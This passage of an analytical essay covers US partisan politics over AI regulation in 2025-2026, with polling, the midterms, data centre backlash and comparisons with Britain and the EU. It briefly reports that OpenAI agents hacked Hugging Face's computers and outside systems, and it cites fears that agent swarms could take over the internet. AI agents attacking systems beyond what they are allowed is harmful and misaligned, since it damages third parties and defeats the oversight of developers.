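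The Senate was less united than it looked in that vote. Ted Cruz, a Republican, had tried to save a shorter version, and many of his colleagues voted to remove the clause only after his compromise collapsed. Supporters tried again late in 2025 with the annual defence bill and failed. In December Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold broadband money from some states. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so these laws remained in force unless a court struck them down.

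The companies have a reasonable case for a single national rule, since a model released in one state is available in all of them. Their opponents' best reply was that Congress proposed to remove the states' rules without replacing them with anything substantial.

Both parties were divided over AI. Among Republicans, Trump, Cruz and David Sacks, the investor who advised Trump on AI, wanted AI companies to move fast. Hawley, Greene, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida and Steve Bannon distrusted those companies and talked about children, jobs and states' rights. Among Democrats, Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania celebrated Amazon's plan in 2025 to spend at least $20 billion on data centres in his state. In December that year, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national halt to data centre construction.

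### From "hoax" to "constitution" in 15 days

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the computers of another AI company, Hugging Face, and Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. Altman agreed that slowing down would be worthwhile despite the drawbacks, and asked the government to help with international coordination.

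Trump answered two days later in a series of posts. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) quotes him as writing that AI destroying humanity "is a HOAX", that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centres, and that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also claimed that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, which is hard to reconcile with calling the danger a hoax.

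Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever wanted rules that could bankrupt them. People who suspect AI companies of exaggerating often ask the same question. Large firms do sometimes want regulation. Philip Morris, the biggest American cigarette maker, supported the 2009 law that put tobacco under federal control, and its rivals complained that the law would protect its lead. AI companies may want rules for a similar reason, or because they are frightened of what they are building, or both.

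According to Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026), Trump had always wanted AI to advance quickly, but in these posts he began accusing Democrats of stoking the panic and put it on the same list as climate change, the Russia investigation and his impeachments. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had suggested a few days earlier that the alarm was a coordinated operation tied to the election. Republican voters had often heard this kind of message on other subjects, which by Zaller's account should make it easy for them to adopt. But the people Trump was contradicting were mostly heads of companies, and some of the best-known critics of AI were in his own party. Salon's *Hoax* (2026) contrasted his remark with calls for regulation from both parties.

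On 29 September Trump invited the companies to lunch. *'We can't stifle it'* (Kinnard, 2026) lists Amodei, Musk, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among the guests. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards, and mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Trump called the controls "morally binding" and said the accord was "almost like a constitution", according to *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (CBS News, 2026).

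This accord is voluntary, whereas a constitution normally lets somebody overrule the people it binds. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks thought the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety. That same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, which illustrated the weakness of relying on the companies. The accord may still be useful. Outside evaluators could find problems that a company would prefer to ignore, and journalists and legislators can hold the signatories to a public promise.

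Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "artificial intelligence". The new name covers ordinary chatbots as well as true superintelligence. It was an odd choice for someone trying to calm the public, since in a survey of 1,000 registered voters taken at about that time for the communications firm Bryson Gillette, 58 per cent opposed companies building superintelligent AI, as Mousicos reports, and 61 per cent thought people would have little or no control over it.

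On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026) adds that the group will also deal with consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups. In the statement quoted by ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), Trump put American leadership first and protecting people's interests second. He mentioned no power to stop a company from releasing a model.

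Trump had not changed his mind about regulation in those three weeks, but with the election a month away, he now treated the subject as worth a response.

### The parties' voters change places

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) describes how the gap closed. Roser gives the June 2026 figures, which Pew Research Center published that September as *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact on jobs*. Each party's figures include independents who lean towards it.

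| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 51% |
| June 2026 | 49% | 56% |

Until 2023, concern about AI rose by about 15 points in each party. After that, it fell by 10 points among Republicans and rose by 10 among Democrats, which helps explain why the national total has barely changed since 2023. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) called the near tie of 2025 a consensus, but Democratic concern was overtaking Republican concern at the time.

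Trump's "hoax" posts cannot have caused any of this, because Pew finished its latest survey 11 weeks before he wrote them. Nearly all of the Republican decline had happened by June 2025, five months after he returned to office. His enthusiasm for AI may have reassured Republicans by then, but the decline was spread over two years and could have begun under Biden. Democrats may also have reacted against Trump more than they followed their own leaders. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula found a similar reaction to climate change coverage, with Republican voters becoming more sceptical after the news carried more messages from Democratic politicians.

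Trust in regulators seems to depend heavily on who is in power. In March 2025, 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 54 per cent of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted the European Union to do so. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats still doubted the American government in February 2026. As the title indicates, Republicans had previously been more skeptical. If Democrats are partly worried about Trump being in charge of AI, a Democratic president could make Republicans the more skeptical party again.

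The Ipsos survey of October 2026 found a larger gap than Pew had. ABC News gives these results by party.

| October 2026 | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is bad for society | 63% | 58% | 47% |
| High risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions | 68% | 63% | 55% |
| High risk of more economic inequality | 66% | 57% | 36% |
| High risk of human extinction | 40% | 34% | 24% |

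Republicans were almost evenly divided on AI's effect on society, with 51 per cent calling it good. Slightly more, 57 per cent, said AI was good for them personally, while 55 per cent of Democrats said it was bad for them personally. The widest gap in the table, 30 points, is on inequality, which the two parties argued about long before chatbots, so some of the division over AI is probably an older disagreement applied to a new subject. Majorities in both parties saw a high risk of hacking and of many jobs disappearing.

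Democrats were also more worried than Republicans about AI's effect on jobs and more likely to consider its risks very serious. Konduparty reports a Reuters/Ipsos survey from June 2026 in which 61 per cent of Democrats and 47 per cent of Republicans worried that someone in their household could lose a job because of AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in late September, 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans said AI's risks were very serious. The 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans was measured within a week of the "hoax" posts, which might have contributed to it. Checking this would require responses to the same question from the week before.

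These divisions are small by American standards. In 2022 Pew found a 55-point gap on climate change, which 78 per cent of Democrats and 23 per cent of Republicans called a major threat to the country. Nearly half of Republicans still feel mainly concern about AI, despite what Trump has said. In October 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and the Associated Press's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) described the worry as crossing party lines.

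Views of AI companies have moved further. The Washington Times (2026), citing the Axios Harris Poll 100, reports that Democrats and Republicans viewed these companies about equally well in 2024, but that by 2026 Democrats had almost no favourable view of them. Yet 35 per cent of Democrats in that poll, compared with 44 per cent of Republicans, said their opinion of AI itself had improved in the past year. A fair number of Democrats seem to view AI more favourably than the companies that make it.

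### Does the worry change votes?

*Poll* (Smith, 2026) reported for NBC News in March that 57 per cent of registered voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Positive feelings about AI were held by 26 per cent, and negative ones by 46 per cent. Of the subjects NBC asked about, only the Democratic Party and Iran were less popular. Voters did not think either party was handling AI well, so neither could expect to gain votes just by mentioning it.

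People can also dislike AI without considering it an important issue. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, without offering a list, and through 2025 hardly anyone named AI or technology. Polls that ask about AI directly find high levels of concern because the question itself brings AI to mind. Jain's headline about voters who think AI could end humanity "and don't care" exaggerates, but it describes the problem facing a candidate who wants to campaign on extinction risk.

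Data centres were a much better campaign issue. Shapiro had welcomed Amazon's billions, but by August he was running a television advertisement that called his Republican opponent, Stacy Garrity, the "number one fan of data centers". Garrity had an advertisement attacking him over data centres in people's backyards. Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, backed a one-year moratorium on building them. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott, a firm ally of Trump, boasted of making data centres pay their own way and protect the electric grid. Alexander (2026) collected these examples in *American opposition to AI grows*. Several came from The New York Times, which quoted the Democratic pollster Anna Greenberg calling opposition "very much a bottom up, organic movement".

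So on data centres, politicians took their views from voters, the reverse of the sequence Zaller described. The issue became political but not very polarised, because candidates of both parties competed to sound tougher on data centres. In surveys by Heatmap, a climate news site, support for data centres had fallen among voters of every party. Even among Republicans, who were the least hostile, opponents now outnumbered supporters.

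A Fox News poll in July found 70 per cent of voters against a data centre and 30 per cent for one. Opponents mostly cited energy and water, and far fewer cited dislike of AI. Votes against a candidate over electricity bills are therefore limited evidence of opposition to AI, and they do not show support for safety tests on new models.

### The money and the results

Before the election of 3 November 2026, AI companies and investors funded super PACs on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. These committees may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with the candidates. Leading the Future, which opposed candidates who wanted strict state laws, started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman of OpenAI. Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and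 the Democrat Brad Carson, set up a rival network called Public First to support candidates who favoured safeguards. Anthropic gave it $20 million.

Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported that by late October the committees opposed to regulation were changing tactics in response to hostility from voters in both parties. Democrats then won control of Congress. AI and cryptocurrency super PACs backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races decided, according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. They had put $74.7 million into the losing side of those races and $28.3 million into the winning side. Most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's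 anti-regulatory efforts".

Public First had an interest in saying so. If each of the twelve races had been an independent coin toss, a given side would still have lost nine or more of them about 7 per cent of the time. Close races are also not independent, because they tend to go the same way in a good year for one party. The president's party usually loses seats at midterm elections, and a Republican who took AI money in a Democratic year might well have lost without it. White's totals also combine two industries, so they do not show the results for AI money alone.

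The committees had a much better record in safe seats. White (2026) notes in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that they were undefeated there because their candidates were always going to win. Money spent on safe seats isn't necessarily wasted. A legislator without a serious opponent may still remember who helped, and one who fears being the next target may avoid the subject of AI. That fear probably helped the industry more than any single seat did, and the losses in November should have reduced it.

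Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats win key races. This is plausible, but people choose a candidate for many reasons, and the cost of living or Trump himself could have produced most of the same results. The local ballot measures, nearly all of which went against data centres, are much clearer evidence, because voters were deciding only that question. Together, the results show that data centres can influence votes, but they do not show this for AI's effect on jobs, and still less for the fear of extinction.

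### Britain and the European Union

In some countries where politicians argue about AI, opinion is not dividing along party lines. In Britain, Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak invited governments and companies to discuss AI's catastrophic risks at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and set up an institute to test the most powerful models. The Labour government that replaced his in 2024 kept the institute but renamed it. Labour had promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill.

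Britain's loudest fight over AI was about copyright. In 2025 the government wanted to make it easier to train AI on published work, and musicians including Elton John and Paul McCartney protested. Beeban Kidron, a film director and independent member of the House of Lords, led the resistance there. The Lords defeated the government several times over its data bill before giving way in June. The fight set creative workers against a government courting technology companies, and Kidron had supporters in every party.

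The European Parliament passed the EU's AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with support from the centre right, the centre left, liberals and greens. The serious disagreement had been between countries in late 2023, when France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for the general-purpose models behind chatbots. France and Germany each had a promising company that made such models. Few European politicians had a company like that to defend in the earlier fight over genetically modified food.

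In both places, party supporters have had few signals to follow because the main parties' leaders have said roughly the same things. Britain's experience also shows a drawback of such agreement, since a promise that no large party opposes can go unfulfilled for years without becoming an embarrassment at an election.

### Is it good for AI to become a party issue?

People who welcome politicisation think it is the only way to get binding rules for companies. Hibbard argued this in 2003. Politicians rarely impose costs on a rich industry unless they expect to lose votes by leaving it alone, and an election lets people punish those who did nothing. The American record since 2023 gives this view some support. While the parties agreed and few voters cared, Congress held hearings and passed almost nothing. Once voters were angry about data centres, governors who had courted developers began to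 set conditions. Even Trump, who opposes regulation, felt he had to produce an accord and a task force before the vote, although the July cyberattack and the companies' own warnings must have contributed.

The argument against making AI a party issue is that party conflict makes rules harder to pass and easier to reverse. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, more than either party usually has. A president can act alone, as Biden did, but the next one can quickly undo the work. Climate policy has also changed with the party in power. Democrats passed large subsidies for clean energy in 2022 without any Republican votes, and Republicans cut many of them in 2025. Companies planning several years ahead cannot rely on rules that may change with each election, and neither can people who hope the rules will keep the public safe.

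Legislators may also address the wrong problems. Yudkowsky predicted in 2001 that frightened politicians would pass unworkable rules, but so far the more common fault is that laws regulate what voters can see. Limits on water use and protections for household electricity bills may be good laws, but they do nothing to make a model less likely to hack another company's computers. Voters notice a higher bill within a month but may never hear about a safety test that a developer skipped, so an election is a poor way to punish the developer for it. To regulate such risks, legislators would need to act before the public demands it, or find a specific incident, like the attack on Hugging Face, that makes the danger visible.

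Much of the harm that critics fear would come only if opinion on AI split along party lines. When Shapiro and Garrity each accuse the other of liking data centres too much, either winner has a reason to restrain developers. If Republican voters come to see every warning about AI as a Democratic trick, their representatives will have a reason to vote against rules they might privately support. Opinion in 2026 was between these two cases, but more polarised than a year earlier.

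Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Any federal AI law in those two years will therefore need either his signature or many Republican votes. The Republicans most likely to provide those votes are the ones who disregarded his "hoax" claim.
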